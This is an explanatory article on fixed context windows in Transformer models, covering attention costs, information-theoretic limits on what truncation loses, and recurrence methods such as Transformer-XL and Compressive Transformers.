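# Fixed context windows in Transformers: what falls outside the window, and how recurrence and history features make up for it

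## What a context window is and why it has a fixed length

A Transformer is a neural network that works on sequences, such as text, sensor readings or event logs. It makes each prediction from a limited number of recent items, called its context window. For example, a model that forecasts electricity demand might have a window of 512 hourly readings, a little over 21 days. To predict the next hour, it can use readings from yesterday and from the same weekday last week, but not the reading from the same week last year, which is 8,736 hours back and outside the window. Engineers can lengthen the window or add a compressed form of the older data to the input.

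### How attention uses the window

A token is one item of the input sequence. In text, a token is a word or a piece of a word; in a record of purchases, it might be one purchase. Some forecasting models combine several consecutive readings into one token, but in the demand example each reading is its own token.

The network turns every token into a vector, a list of *d* numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. *Introduction to Transformers* (Xiao and Zhu, 2023) describes the standard design, in which each layer consists of an attention step and a feed-forward step. The feed-forward step handles each token's vector separately, so information moves from one token to another only through attention. The window's properties therefore follow from how attention works.

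For each token, the layer multiplies the token's vector by three trained matrices and so obtains three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. Queries and keys serve for matching, while values carry the content that the layer passes on. To update token *i*, the layer takes the dot product of its query with the key of every token *j* and divides by √*d*, which gives a score for each pair. A function called softmax then raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and add up to one. These are the attention weights α. The new vector for token *i* is the weighted sum of the values:

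c(i) = α(i,1)·v(1) + α(i,2)·v(2) + … + α(i,m)·v(m)

where *m* is the number of tokens in the input. Real models run several of these computations side by side in each layer, with smaller vectors, and call each one a head.

In models that predict the next token, the layer must also ignore every token after token *i*, because the training sequence includes the tokens the model is learning to predict. A causal mask does this by replacing the score of every later token with minus infinity. Since *e* to the power of minus infinity is zero, later tokens get a weight of exactly zero, so token 5 draws only on tokens 1 to 5.

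Suppose the window held just three readings and the newest one's query gave them scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their weights would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If last year's reading were also in the window and scored 5, its weight would be 0.93. Outside the window it has no key or value, so the sum above has no term for it, and changing the reading would not change the forecast at all. This is different from having a small weight, which further training might raise.

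That statement holds for one forward pass, meaning one run of the network over only the tokens in the window. If last year's readings were in the training data, they may have helped set the trained matrices. The readings inside the window may also reflect them indirectly, since a town with high demand last winter probably has high demand this winter too. How much a forecaster loses by leaving out readings beyond the window depends on the data, and researchers can measure it.

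Xiao and Zhu point out that attention has the advantage of connecting any two tokens in its input directly, while recurrent networks read a sequence in order and pass information along step by step. These direct connections also give the window its sharp edge. With a 512-token window, the model can attend to a token 500 places back as easily as to the previous one, but it can't attend to a token 513 places back at all.

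### What sets the limit

The attention formula works for any window length *m*, not just 512. Computing resources and the way people train these models both limit the window.

The number of attention scores grows quadratically with the window length *m*. Each head in each layer compares every token's query with every token's key, which produces *m* × *m* scores. A window of 512 hourly readings requires about 262,000 scores per head in each layer. A full year, or 8,760 readings, would require about 77 million, which is 293 times as many scores for a window 17 times as long. The causal mask makes roughly half of the scores unnecessary, but the growth is still quadratic.

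A language model that writes text one token at a time can avoid repeating most of this work. The causal mask prevents earlier tokens from depending on later ones, so the earlier tokens' keys and values do not change when a new token arrives. The software stores them in an attention cache and computes only one row of scores for each new token. This takes more memory, because the cache holds a key and a value for every token in every layer and head.

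Take a model with 32 layers, each with 8 key-value heads of 128 dimensions, that stores every number in 2 bytes. (Many models have more query heads than key-value heads and let several queries share one set of keys and values, precisely to keep this figure down.) One token then occupies

2 (key and value) × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 131,072 bytes, or 128 KiB.

Llama 3.1 8B, a language model Meta openly released in 2024, needs a 16 GiB cache for a full window of 131,072 tokens. Its 8 billion weights take up about 16 billion bytes at the same precision, so one full window for one user needs about as much memory as the model itself. At a million tokens, the cache would take up about 128 GiB for a single user.

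Prices partly reflect this computation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a rate of 10 dollars per million input tokens, which doubles for the whole request once the prompt passes 272,000 tokens. A prompt of 270,000 tokens costs 2.70 dollars, and one of 300,000 costs 6 dollars. Prices also reflect commercial choices, so they are only a rough guide to what the computation costs.

The way a model encodes position can also limit its window. Attention by itself ignores order, so shuffling the earlier tokens leaves the weighted sum unchanged. The original Transformer therefore adds sin(j / 10000^(2k/d)) and cos(j / 10000^(2k/d)) to the vector of the token at position *j*, for successive values of *k*. Some of these waves repeat every few tokens, but with *d* = 512 the slowest takes about 60,000 positions to complete a cycle. The formula gives values for any position, but training on 512 positions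 covers less than one percent of that slowest cycle. The model's matrices aren't adjusted for the rest, and its output there can be badly wrong. A model that instead learns a separate vector for each position has no vector for positions beyond the last one. Encoding the distance between two tokens, rather than their absolute positions, reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because a longer window can still contain distances greater than any in training.

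Finally, the window has a fixed length because engineers cut long training records into segments of fixed length, and the network processes each segment as if it were a complete sequence. They cut the records because training must keep every layer's intermediate results in memory until it has computed the corrections to the weights, and longer segments need more memory. Four years of hourly demand make about 35,000 readings, or 68 segments of 512. No segment contains two readings a year apart, so the network cannot learn to connect them during training. Early tokens in a segment have few readings before them, and the average token has only about 256. Lengthening the window after such training would give the model older data that it had not been trained to use.

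### Three lengths that share a name

People use "context length" for at least three quantities, and the differences affect what a model can do with old data.

The training segment length is the number of tokens in each piece of text the model was trained on. The advertised window is the maximum number of tokens the developer lets the model take in per request. It can be longer than most of the training segments, because developers often train on shorter segments first and then continue for a while on longer ones, with adjusted position encodings. A model may therefore have had little training at its advertised length.

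The window's length is also partly a product decision. According to Anthropic's *Context windows* guide, Claude Opus 4.8 has a window of 1 million tokens through Anthropic's own API and 200,000 on Microsoft Foundry, a cloud service. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists 500,000 tokens for the same model in the Claude chat app.

A single layer's window can be much shorter than either of these. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B* model card lists a context window of up to 256,000 tokens for the Gemma 4 family of open models, but most layers in these models attend only to a short sliding window of recent tokens. The primer *Gemma 4* describes how these layers alternate with layers that attend to the whole context window. For one Gemma 4 model with 48 layers, the specification site ApX lists a sliding window of 1,024 tokens and a ratio of 83.3 percent, which is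 consistent with 40 sliding-window layers and 8 that attend to the whole context window.

ApX gives 8 key-value heads of 256 dimensions, at 2 bytes per number. With those dimensions, the cache would take 96 GiB if all 48 layers attended to 262,144 tokens. If 40 of the layers keep only the last 1,024 tokens, it takes a little over 16 GiB, nearly all of it for the 8 full layers. However, only those 8 layers can directly attend to a token 5,000 places back. Information from it can still reach the other layers indirectly, since they work on vectors that the full layers have already updated.

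### How long windows are in late 2026

The leading language models now have context windows of about 1 million tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page lists 1 million for the model, which was released in September 2026, with up to 128,000 tokens of output. OpenAI lists 1,050,000 for GPT-6 Astra, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) model card gives up to 1 million. For the newer Gemini 4 Argon, 杨 (2026) gives 1,048,576 in *谷歌 Gemini 4 Argon 上线，输出词元上限 100 万个*, a report on the Chinese news site DoNews. Anthropic estimates that 200,000 tokens are about 500 pages of text, so a million would be about 2,500 pages.

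These totals include what the model writes. OpenAI's figure splits into at most 922,000 tokens of input and 128,000 of output, and in Gemini 4 Argon the input, the model's reasoning and its answer all share one window. A long answer therefore leaves less room for older material. The software around the model determines what happens when a conversation outgrows the window. Anthropic's programming interface stops the answer at the limit, while chat apps can drop the oldest text first. The dropped text then no longer affects the answers, and users may not notice that it is gone.

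Models do not always use a long window well, and Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall decline as the number of tokens grows. This may be partly because the softmax divides a fixed total weight among all the tokens present. A token that scores 5 receives about 60 percent of the weight alongside 100 tokens that score 0, but only 1.5 percent alongside 10,000. Trained models can learn wider gaps between scores, so this effect makes long windows harder to use but does not set a fixed limit. The position of the material can matter too. Language models in 2023 often did worse when the relevant passage was in the middle of a long input than when it was near either end. The usable length is therefore often shorter than the advertised one, and it varies with the task.

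Windows for time series are much shorter. Google's forecasting model TimesFM accepted 512 readings in its first version, and version 2.5, from September 2025, accepts about 16,000. Amazon's Chronos-2, released the following month, accepts 8,192. With hourly data, the Chronos-2 window covers 341 days, about three weeks too few to include the same week last year. The TimesFM window includes that week because it covers nearly two years. But a window's length is fixed in tokens, not time, so if a meter reports every 15 minutes, 16,000 readings cover less than six months and the same week last year falls outside the window.

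## How much information lies outside the window

A short window makes a model's predictions worse only if the older tokens contain useful information that the tokens inside the window lack. This winter's demand readings, for example, carry some of the same information as last winter's. Information theory measures the missing information in bits, and one theorem limits how much of it there can be on average.

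### Measuring the loss from truncation

The entropy of the next token, written H, is the average uncertainty about it. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of zero. Knowing past tokens usually lowers the entropy, so the loss from keeping only the last ℓ tokens is a difference between two entropies:

loss(ℓ) = H(next token | last ℓ tokens) − H(next token | all past tokens)

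The vertical bar means "given". This difference is the conditional mutual information, the information that the older tokens give about the next one to a predictor that already has the last ℓ tokens.

The same number also measures how far the best forecast from the window is from the best forecast from the full record. Suppose the next token records whether demand will exceed a power plant's capacity. The best forecast from the full record gives this a probability of 90 percent, while the best forecast from the window alone gives 50 percent. The KL divergence between the two forecasts takes the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities for each outcome, weights it by the full-record probability and adds up the results: 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5) = 0.53 bits. The average of this divergence over all the histories that might occur is loss(ℓ).

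An ideal predictor never does worse with a longer window, because it can ignore the extra tokens. *Memory Prediction Excess* (Jiang, 2026) proves that the best achievable probability of guessing the next token correctly never falls as the history lengthens. This probability stops rising once the history reaches the Markov order, the number of recent tokens beyond which older ones add nothing.

### An upper limit on the average loss

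The mutual information I between past and future is the number of bits that the whole past gives about everything that follows. Sharan, Kakade and colleagues (2016), in *Prediction with a Short Memory*, proved that the best predictor with a window of ℓ tokens has an average loss of at most I/ℓ. The bound holds however far apart related tokens are, so a sequence with dependencies across a million tokens can still be easy to predict on average from a short window if I is small.

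This is because when a short-window predictor does badly on a token that the full history would have made predictable, that token must carry information about the distant past. The token is now inside the window and helps with the next predictions. Since the past holds only I bits of information about the future, errors of this kind soon become rare.

The proof divides the sequence into blocks of ℓ tokens and considers a predictor that sees only the earlier tokens in the current block. Over one block, its losses add up to the information that the tokens before the block give about those in it, which is at most I. A sliding window of ℓ tokens always reaches back at least to the start of the block, so its loss at each step is no greater. Its losses over the block therefore total at most I, an average of at most I/ℓ per token.

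For some processes, I is easy to bound. In a hidden Markov model, an unobserved state produces each token and then changes to another state with fixed probabilities. The past can affect the future only through the current state, and a choice among *n* states carries at most log₂ *n* bits. A machine with ten components, each either sound or worn, has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 hidden states, so I is at most 10 bits, and a window of 100 tokens keeps the average loss to at most 0.1 bit. That is small but not negligible, since it is about the average loss from forecasting 50 percent for an event whose true probability is 68 percent. With 1,000 tokens, the bound would be 0.01 bit.

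This limit holds even if the hidden state never settles down. Sharan and colleagues give the example of a process that repeats one sequence of *n* binary digits forever. Each digit returns only after *n* steps, but a predictor that has learned the sequence doesn't need a window that long. If the sequence consists of 1,024 random digits, a stretch of 20 has about one chance in a thousand of matching any other stretch in the cycle, so the last 20 digits are usually enough to identify the position and predict the next digit.

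No general limit can be better than this by more than a constant factor. For some hidden Markov models with *n* states, any predictor needs a window of at least a constant times (log *n*)/ε to bring its average loss below ε. The paper's simplest illustration is a process that emits a run of random bits and then repeats the beginning of the run. Suppose it emits 900 random bits, repeats the first 100 and starts over, and the predictor knows where it is in this cycle. A window of 899 tokens never contains the original of the bit that comes next, so the predictor loses one full bit at each of the 100 repeats, an average of 0.1 bit over the 1,000 steps of the cycle. The past shares an average of 90 bits of information with the future, so the limit I/ℓ is 90/899, or about 0.1001 bit, which is almost equal to the actual loss. A window of 900 tokens would bring the loss to zero.

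The theorem assumes a predictor that knows the true probabilities. A trained model must estimate them, and Sharan and colleagues show that its average error is the truncation loss plus the estimation error. The estimation error can be much larger. A predictor that learns by counting what followed each possible window needs data for every window, and there are 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) different windows of 100 binary tokens. They also show that, under a conjecture from complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can succeed with much less data on certain hidden Markov models. These hidden Markov models rely on parity checks, which a little noise would disrupt, so real data may be easier.

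The quantity I also does not give the size of the memory that a model would need to keep everything useful. In some processes, the shortest complete summary of the past is exponentially longer than I.

### Small averages and critical errors

Suppose an operator sets a valve to A or B at random, and a controller must act on that setting 1,000 steps later. Nothing in between reveals the choice. A controller with a 500-step window loses one bit at the final step and nothing at the others, an average of 0.001 bit per step, but its final decision is wrong half the time.

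The same average can come from errors that hardly matter. A predictor that forecasts 50 percent for each of 1,000 yes-or-no events whose true probability is 51.9 percent also loses about 0.001 bit per step. The average alone does not distinguish this predictor from the controller that has lost the valve setting.

Sharan and colleagues read their theorem as a kind of negative result for tasks where distant dependencies matter, such as following a story. They conclude that "average error is not a good metric for training and evaluating models", because a simple short-window predictor can score well while missing every long dependency, provided there are few of them. They consider average error meaningful for financial forecasting and for the low-level language predictions in text recognition, where many small gains add up. For other uses, they suggest scoring a model only at selected steps,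 much as a question-answering test does, or giving more credit for correct predictions of rare tokens.

### Four kinds of lost information

Information outside the window varies in how quickly a longer window recovers it and how much storage is needed to replace the missing tokens. It therefore helps to separate four kinds: levels and rates, repeats at a known distance, one-off facts and instructions, and hidden conditions.

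Slowly changing levels and rates include a household's typical electricity use and the number of orders a customer places per month. The recent readings in a window usually give a good estimate of a level. If the level is constant and the readings vary around it independently with a normal distribution, estimating it from ℓ readings instead of knowing it exactly raises the loss by about 0.72/ℓ bits per prediction, or 0.0014 bits for 512 readings. Rates of rare events are harder to estimate. If a meter fails once every 1,000 hours on average, a window of 512 hours contains no failure about 60 percent of the time, and the model then cannot tell this meter from a more reliable one. A single running number, such as a memory trace, can hold a level or a rate. A memory trace is an exponentially weighted average of past observations.

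When data repeat at a known distance, a longer window may not help until it reaches the earlier occurrence. In the process with 900 random bits, windows of 100 and 899 tokens have the same loss. Demand at the same hour of the same weekday last year is a less extreme example, because recent weeks partly substitute for it. If that reading is all the model lacks, copying it into the input replaces more than 8,000 tokens.

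A fact or instruction may appear only once and matter much later, such as a patient's penicillin allergy or a user's instruction that a software agent never email a certain client. If nobody mentions it again, recent tokens can't replace it, and averaging the history would blur it. The model needs exact recall, and it is often impossible to predict which fact will be needed or when. The average loss is also least informative in these cases, as with the valve.

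Hidden conditions, such as wear in a machine or the early stage of an illness, don't appear in any single token, so a predictor has to infer them from many. *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example, the Even process, which emits 0s and 1s so that every run of 1s between two 0s has an even length. After 0, 1, 1, 1 the next token must be a 1, while after 0, 1, 1 it can be either. The predictor only needs to know whether the number of 1s since the last 0 is odd or even, but it can't tell if the window contains only 1s. This can happen with a window of any length, so the process has an infinite Markov order even though it has only two hidden states.

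The loss still falls quickly as the window grows. If a fair coin decides between a 0 and another pair of 1s, a window of 20 tokens contains only 1s about once in 1,000 steps. One stored bit that flips at each 1 and resets at each 0 would remove the loss entirely after the first 0.

Real histories mix these kinds. A customer's purchase history may include a steady rate, a yearly repeat, a single request never to receive substitutes, and a gradual change in circumstances. A method that preserves one of these may lose the others.

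### What longer windows gain in text

Nobody knows the true probabilities of language, so researchers use trained models to estimate how much information older text carries. They give a model more and more of the preceding text and record the code length, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The average code length can't fall below the true entropy. If it keeps falling as the context grows, the older text is helping the model predict the next token.

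In 1951, Claude Shannon used people's guesses to suggest that the entropy of English per character levels off after about 100 characters of context. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, repeated the test with four language models. On web text, the code length was still falling at about 10,000 characters, or roughly 2,000 tokens, and three of the models agreed almost perfectly beyond 1,000 characters. The code length also fell on Wikipedia articles but appeared to level off on poetry. If direct dependence between characters ended at some fixed distance, the code length would stop falling beyond it.

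The average again combines very different tokens. As the context grew, a larger share of tokens became almost perfectly predictable. Scheibner and colleagues found that these tokens accounted for about half of the fall in average uncertainty, and slightly better predictions for the remaining tokens accounted for the other half.

Another possible explanation for the long decline is that a document has an unobserved property, such as its topic or style, that each passage reveals a little more precisely. A fixed window would then lose information about that property rather than specific facts far back in the text. But the same paper points out that, under this explanation, text whose topic was fully known would have to be very predictable, with an entropy below half a bit per character. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) develops a related account, in which the slow decline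 comes from remaining uncertainty about a hidden grammar.

*A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language* (Barenholtz, 2026) separates the effect of word order from that of topic by comparing intact context with the same words in scrambled order. It measures the difference in perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, which is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing among. In ten collections of text and speech from six language families, the extra benefit of the correct order fell roughly in proportion to 1/*d*, where *d* is the distance in tokens. There are ten times as many tokens between 100 and 1,000 places back as between 10 and 100, and each has about a tenth of the effect, so both bands contribute about the same amount. With log-probabilities instead of perplexity, the decline was steeper, and each tenfold band contributed about two thirds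 as much as the one before. The measurements stop near 1,000 tokens and exclude any benefit from vocabulary and topic alone.

Kim (2026), in *Polynomial Context-Truncation Sensitivity in Autoregressive Language Models*, tested truncation more directly by comparing a small model's next-token probabilities given a whole passage with those given only its last *w* tokens. The passages were 1,024 tokens long, 100 from books and 100 from Python code. The difference in probabilities was proportional to about *w* to the power −0.44 for books and −0.38 for code. At those rates, halving the difference takes a window about 4.8 times as long for books and 6.2 times as long for code. Under the exponential decay that many theoretical models assume, each halving would take the same number of additional tokens. Another formula fitted slightly better within the measured range, so the safe conclusion is only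 that the decline is slower than exponential.

Recent tokens were still by far the most useful. When Kim kept the first 4 tokens of a book passage and the most recent 508, the KL divergence from the full-passage prediction was about 0.04, compared with 3.4 for 512 tokens chosen at random from the passage. Both figures measure divergence from one model's own full-passage prediction, which may itself be wrong.

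Slow declines like these limit the use of the I/ℓ theorem for text. Riechers and colleagues calculate I by adding up, over all window lengths, the amount by which the entropy of the next token exceeds its final value. If this excess falls more slowly than 1/ℓ, the sum is infinite. The engineer Wolfgang Hilberg argued in 1990 that Shannon's data fit a decline proportional to 1/√ℓ, and at that rate I doubles whenever the text becomes four times as long. The theorem would still hold, but no single window length would guarantee a small loss for texts of every length.

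The average gain from a longer window becomes very small at longer distances. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?*, ran three language models on six books with windows from about 2,000 to 64,000 tokens. For one of the models, Yi, making the window 32 times as long lowered the average loss from 3.04 to 2.91 bits per token. The first doubling lowered it by 0.039 bits and the last by only 0.013. In that last doubling, predictions improved for 40 percent of the tokens and worsened for 35 percent. Nouns, adjectives, the first tokens of words, and phrases that had appeared often in the added text gained most.

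Hu and colleagues also found that the models became more confident with longer input, whether or not they were right. Some of the measured gain may therefore come from sharper probabilities rather than information in the distant text. A flat curve can also mean either that the older tokens are useless or that the model cannot use them, as *Forgetting Transformer* (2025) points out.

Retrieval experiments confirm that a small average can hide a critical error. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, asked a model to return the number stored on a named line of a long input. Most of the expected answer is standard wording that a model can predict from a short window, and only the number requires the distant line. Perplexity on the number correlated closely with the model's accuracy, while perplexity on the standard wording was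 almost unrelated to it.

They then looked for similar tokens in ordinary text, a collection of government reports, by comparing each token's probability given the full context with its probability given only a short recent stretch. Fewer than 10 percent of the tokens became more than about seven times as probable with the full context. Perplexity on these tokens alone had a correlation of −0.96 with models' scores on a benchmark of long-context tasks, while ordinary perplexity had no correlation with the scores. The −0.96 is negative because lower perplexity is better. *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* (2024) found that LLaMA2, with a window of only 4,096 tokens, could match the perplexity of models with much longer windows. The mismatch between ordinary perplexity and long-context performance helps explain this result.

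All these measurements vary the context of an already trained model. Changing the window during training can have a different effect, because it also changes what the model learns. Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, trained language models of 20 million to 750 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of long books. They varied the training window from 512 to 32,768 tokens and kept the data and the number of updates the same. Loss on a set of language-modelling tests was lowest with a window of around 8,192 tokens and rose with longer windows. Scores on language understanding and on multiple-choice questions without supporting documents peaked at a shorter window, around 2,048 tokens.

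An ideal predictor could not show such a decline, so it must come from estimation error. Uzunoglu and colleagues suggest that training stores less information in a model's weights when the model can find that information in its context. When they fine-tuned existing models with relevant documents in the input, the models did better with helpful documents at test time and worse without any. In the book experiment, both the early gains and the later decline disappeared in a control that removed the distant context but kept the sequence length, which suggests that the distant text caused both. These models were small, and the tests supplied no long documents, so the best training window may be longer for larger models or for tasks that depend on long inputs.

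## Carrying cached states from one segment to the next: Transformer-XL and its successors

Cutting long records into segments leaves the first tokens of each segment with almost no context, even when their sentence began in the previous one. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Transformer-XL*, called this context fragmentation. Because the cuts usually ignore sentence boundaries, fragmentation makes training less efficient even on text without long-range dependencies.

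At test time, researchers avoided the problem by sliding the segment forward one token at a time. This gave every prediction a full segment of context, but the model had to recompute all its layers for each new token. It couldn't reuse its earlier hidden states because each slide changed the tokens' position numbers and removed a token that the others had attended to. Transformer-XL instead keeps the hidden states from one segment and lets the next segment attend to them.

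### One step of the recurrence

The vectors that one layer passes to the next are called hidden states. Let H be the hidden states that enter a given layer for the current segment, arranged as a table with one row for each of the *L* tokens. Let P be the states that entered the same layer for the previous segment, which the software has saved. The layer then computes

E = [SG(P) ∘ H]

Q = H·W_q,  K = E·W_k,  V = E·W_v

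H′ = Layer(Q, K, V)

The circle means stacking P on top of H, so E has 2*L* rows. The three W matrices produce queries, keys and values as in an ordinary Transformer, and H′ goes on to the next layer. SG means "stop gradient".

The keys and values come from both segments, but the queries come only from the current one, because the model has already processed the previous segment's tokens. With *L* = 512, the first token of a segment can attend to 512 earlier tokens instead of none. The layer computes 512 × 1,024 scores, half as many as a single segment of 1,024 tokens would need. The survey *Efficient Transformers* (2020) classifies this recurrence separately from methods that skip some of the scores, so engineers can combine the two.

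Training a network involves tracing each error back through the computations that produced it and adjusting the weights. The stop-gradient operation ends this trace at the cached states and treats them as fixed numbers. Training therefore doesn't need to keep the previous segment's intermediate results, which would take as much memory as training on a longer segment.

The drawback is that training can improve how the current segment reads the cache, but it can't directly change what the previous segment stored in it. If a detail matters only 800 tokens later, the error at that point can't correct the computation that should have stored the detail. The detail is therefore likely to survive only if storing similar details also helped within a segment.

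The cache can also hold more than one segment. Dai and colleagues used a cache of *M* states per layer, with *M* equal to the segment length in training and several times larger in testing.

### Why the positions must be relative

The original Transformer numbers tokens from the start of the segment. Google Research's blog post on the method, *Transformer-XL*, gives the example of two four-token segments. Once the cache joins them, their positions are 0, 1, 2, 3, 0, 1, 2, 3. The third token of each segment has the same position vector, so the positions don't show which one is more recent.

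Transformer-XL encodes the distance between two tokens instead. The score for token *i* attending to token *j* is

score(i, j) = q(i)·k(j) + q(i)·r(i−j) + u·k(j) + v·r(i−j)

where q and k are the query and key, and r(i−j) is a vector for the distance between the tokens. To obtain r, the layer takes sine and cosine values for that distance and multiplies them by a trained matrix. The vectors u and v are also trained and don't depend on which token is asking.

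The first term compares the content of the two tokens, as in ordinary attention. The second weights distances according to the attending token's content, so an adjective, for instance, could give more weight to its neighbours. The third gives some kinds of content more weight everywhere, and the fourth gives some distances more weight for every token. When the model moves to a new segment, a cached token is further away, and its score changes accordingly.

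The sines and cosines are defined for any distance, so the model can use a longer cache in testing than in training. One model trained with a backpropagation length of only 128 tokens predicted best when it could attend to 500 earlier tokens. In the same test, Peter Shaw and colleagues' 2018 relative encoding, which has only the first two terms, gained nothing from a longer cache.

### Nominal reach: layers times memory

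A Transformer-XL with 12 layers and 512 cached states per layer can, in principle, use information from 6,144 tokens back. When the top layer updates the first token of a segment, it uses the states that layer 11 produced for the previous 512 tokens. The oldest of those states belongs to the first token of the previous segment, and layer 11 computed it from layer-10 states up to 512 tokens further back. Each lower layer adds another 512 tokens, down to layer 1, which uses the original token vectors, for a total of 12 × 512 = 6,144.

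Transformer-XL's reach into earlier segments grows with depth because information moves up one layer each time it crosses into a new segment. The output of layer 3 in one segment enters layer 4 in the next. After enough segments, the information reaches the top layer and can't be carried further. A conventional recurrent network doesn't have this limit because it feeds each layer's state back into the same layer.

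The cache holds states for only the last 512 of the 6,144 tokens. Older tokens affect the model only through their contribution to newer states, which weakens at each step. The model can therefore look up a name from 400 tokens back directly, but information about a name from 4,000 tokens back must pass through the states of several intermediate tokens.

### What the 2019 experiments measured

Transformer-XL set records on several language-modelling tests in 2019. On WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles averaging 3,600 words, it lowered the best perplexity from 20.5 to 18.3. On enwik8, 100 million bytes of raw Wikipedia text, a 12-layer Transformer-XL matched a 64-layer plain Transformer while using 17 percent as many parameters.

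To compare effective reach, Dai and colleagues grouped models with the same number of parameters and lengthened each model's context in steps. They stopped when the next step reduced perplexity by less than 1 percent relative to a baseline shared by the group. They did this for all tokens and again for the 10 percent that were hardest to predict from a short context. The table gives the resulting context lengths in tokens.

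| Model | Hardest 10 percent | All tokens |
|---|---|---|
| **Group 1** | | |
| Transformer-XL, 151 million parameters | 900 | 700 |
| QRNN (a recurrent network) | 500 | 300 |
| LSTM (a recurrent network) | 400 | 200 |
| **Group 2** | | |
| Transformer-XL, 128 million parameters | 700 | 500 |
| The same with Shaw's encoding | 400 | 300 |
| The same without the cache | 300 | 300 |
| Plain Transformer | 128 | 128 |

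According to the paper's summary, Transformer-XL learns dependencies 80 percent longer than recurrent networks and 450 percent longer than plain Transformers. These figures come from the hardest tokens, where its effective reach was 900 tokens against 500 for the recurrent network, and 700 against 128 for the plain Transformer. The 450 percent figure is partly due to the short segment chosen for the plain Transformer, which can't reach beyond the length it trained on. Even the 900-token reach was far below the 10,240 tokens that the 16-layer model with 640 cached states could in principle draw on.

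Removing the cache from the 128-million-parameter model raised its perplexity on WikiText-103 from 26.8 to 29.0. This comparison is slightly unfair because the model without a cache could have used the freed memory for longer segments. Lengthening its segments from 128 to 176 tokens brought its memory use up to that of the cached model and lowered its perplexity to 28.0, roughly halving the difference. Keeping the cache but replacing the position encoding with Shaw's gave 27.9.

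Another experiment used the One Billion Word collection, whose sentences are in random order, so earlier sentences provide no useful information. Removing the cache still raised perplexity from 25.2 to 27.1, about 8 percent, which is close to the percentage increase on WikiText-103. Because the models and data differed, the two figures don't show exactly how much of the gain on Wikipedia came from distant text, but they suggest that much of it came from giving the first tokens of each segment a normal amount of context.

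Transformer-XL was also faster than the plain model in testing, because it didn't recompute the whole segment for each prediction. It was 363 times as fast with 800 tokens of context and up to 1,874 times as fast with 3,800.

### Compressing old states instead of dropping them

Transformer-XL discards states that no longer fit in its cache. In *Compressive Transformers for Long-Range Sequence Modelling*, Rae, Potapenko and colleagues (2019) compressed them instead. Each layer of their model has an ordinary cache of *n_m* states and a compressed cache of *n_cm* states. When a new segment pushes the oldest states out of the ordinary cache, a small function turns every *c* of them into one and adds the result to the compressed cache. The oldest compressed states eventually drop out too. Each layer attends to both caches in the usual way.

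A compressed state stands for *c* tokens, so the nominal reach becomes

layers × (n_m + c × n_cm)

If the 12-layer model above splits its 512 cached states into 256 ordinary and 256 compressed ones, with *c* = 3, its reach rises from 6,144 to 12 × (256 + 3 × 256) = 12,288 tokens, while the number of attention scores stays the same.

The information that survives compression depends on how the model learns to compress. One option is to train the compression function to rebuild the original states, which aims to keep all their information. Another is to run attention over both the original and the compressed states and penalize any difference in the result. This lets the function discard information that the current tokens don't attend to, and it worked best, with 0.973 bits per character on enwik8 compared with 0.984 for rebuilding. Averaging neighbouring states gave 0.982. Training the function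 only through the model's prediction errors over two segments gave the worst result, 0.996.

The better method handles one-off facts poorly. The model might not attend to a patient's allergy until a doctor considers a prescription much later in the text. If the states that contain the allergy leave the ordinary cache before then, nothing in the training objective trains the compression function to preserve it.

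On PG-19, a collection of books published before 1919, the 36-layer Compressive Transformer reached a perplexity of 33.6, compared with 36.3 for a Transformer-XL of the same depth, a difference of about 0.11 bits per word. On WikiText-103 it reached 17.1, compared with 18.1. The best version on that dataset had 500 ordinary and 1,500 compressed states and a compression rate of 4, so a single layer could cover 6,500 tokens, more than an average article. The improvement was mostly in rare words. Perplexity fell by about 20 percent for words that appeared fewer than 1,000 times in the training data and by 2.6 percent for words that appeared more than 10,000 times.

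On enwik8, the Compressive Transformer improved on Transformer-XL only from 0.98 to 0.97 bits per character, about as much as Rae and colleagues gained by changing the training schedule. Both models became much worse when the learning rate fell to near zero during training. Rae and colleagues suspected that the models had come to depend on constant weight updates while reading one long article. Updating the weights only once every four steps in the later part of training improved their Transformer-XL from 0.995 to 0.984.

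Compression helped more in a reinforcement learning task. An agent explored a room in a simulated 3D environment, had to remember the object there, and then had to choose a different object in a second room. With 64 ordinary and 64 compressed states, agents with a compression rate of 4 learned fastest and reached human-level scores, while agents without compression learned the task less well. Merging successive video frames loses little information because they are very similar.

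### Passing memory tokens between segments

Both models lose track of information once it has climbed through all the layers. Bulatov, Kuratov and Burtsev (2022), in *Recurrent Memory Transformer*, removed this limit by passing information from the top of the network back to the bottom. They add *m* extra vectors, called memory tokens, at both ends of each segment:

input(τ) = [memory(τ) ∘ segment(τ) ∘ memory(τ)]

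memory(τ+1) = the top layer's output for the final *m* positions

The segment's tokens read from the copy of the memory at the start because the causal mask hides the copy at the end. The end copy can attend to the whole segment, so it collects information for the next one. Its output becomes the next segment's memory at both ends.

The model processes the memory through all its layers again in each segment, so information can in principle pass through any number of segments. The memory tokens are a recurrent state that the model updates once per segment, rather than at every token as in conventional recurrent networks. The limit is now the memory's capacity, because *m* vectors must hold everything the model retains from the past.

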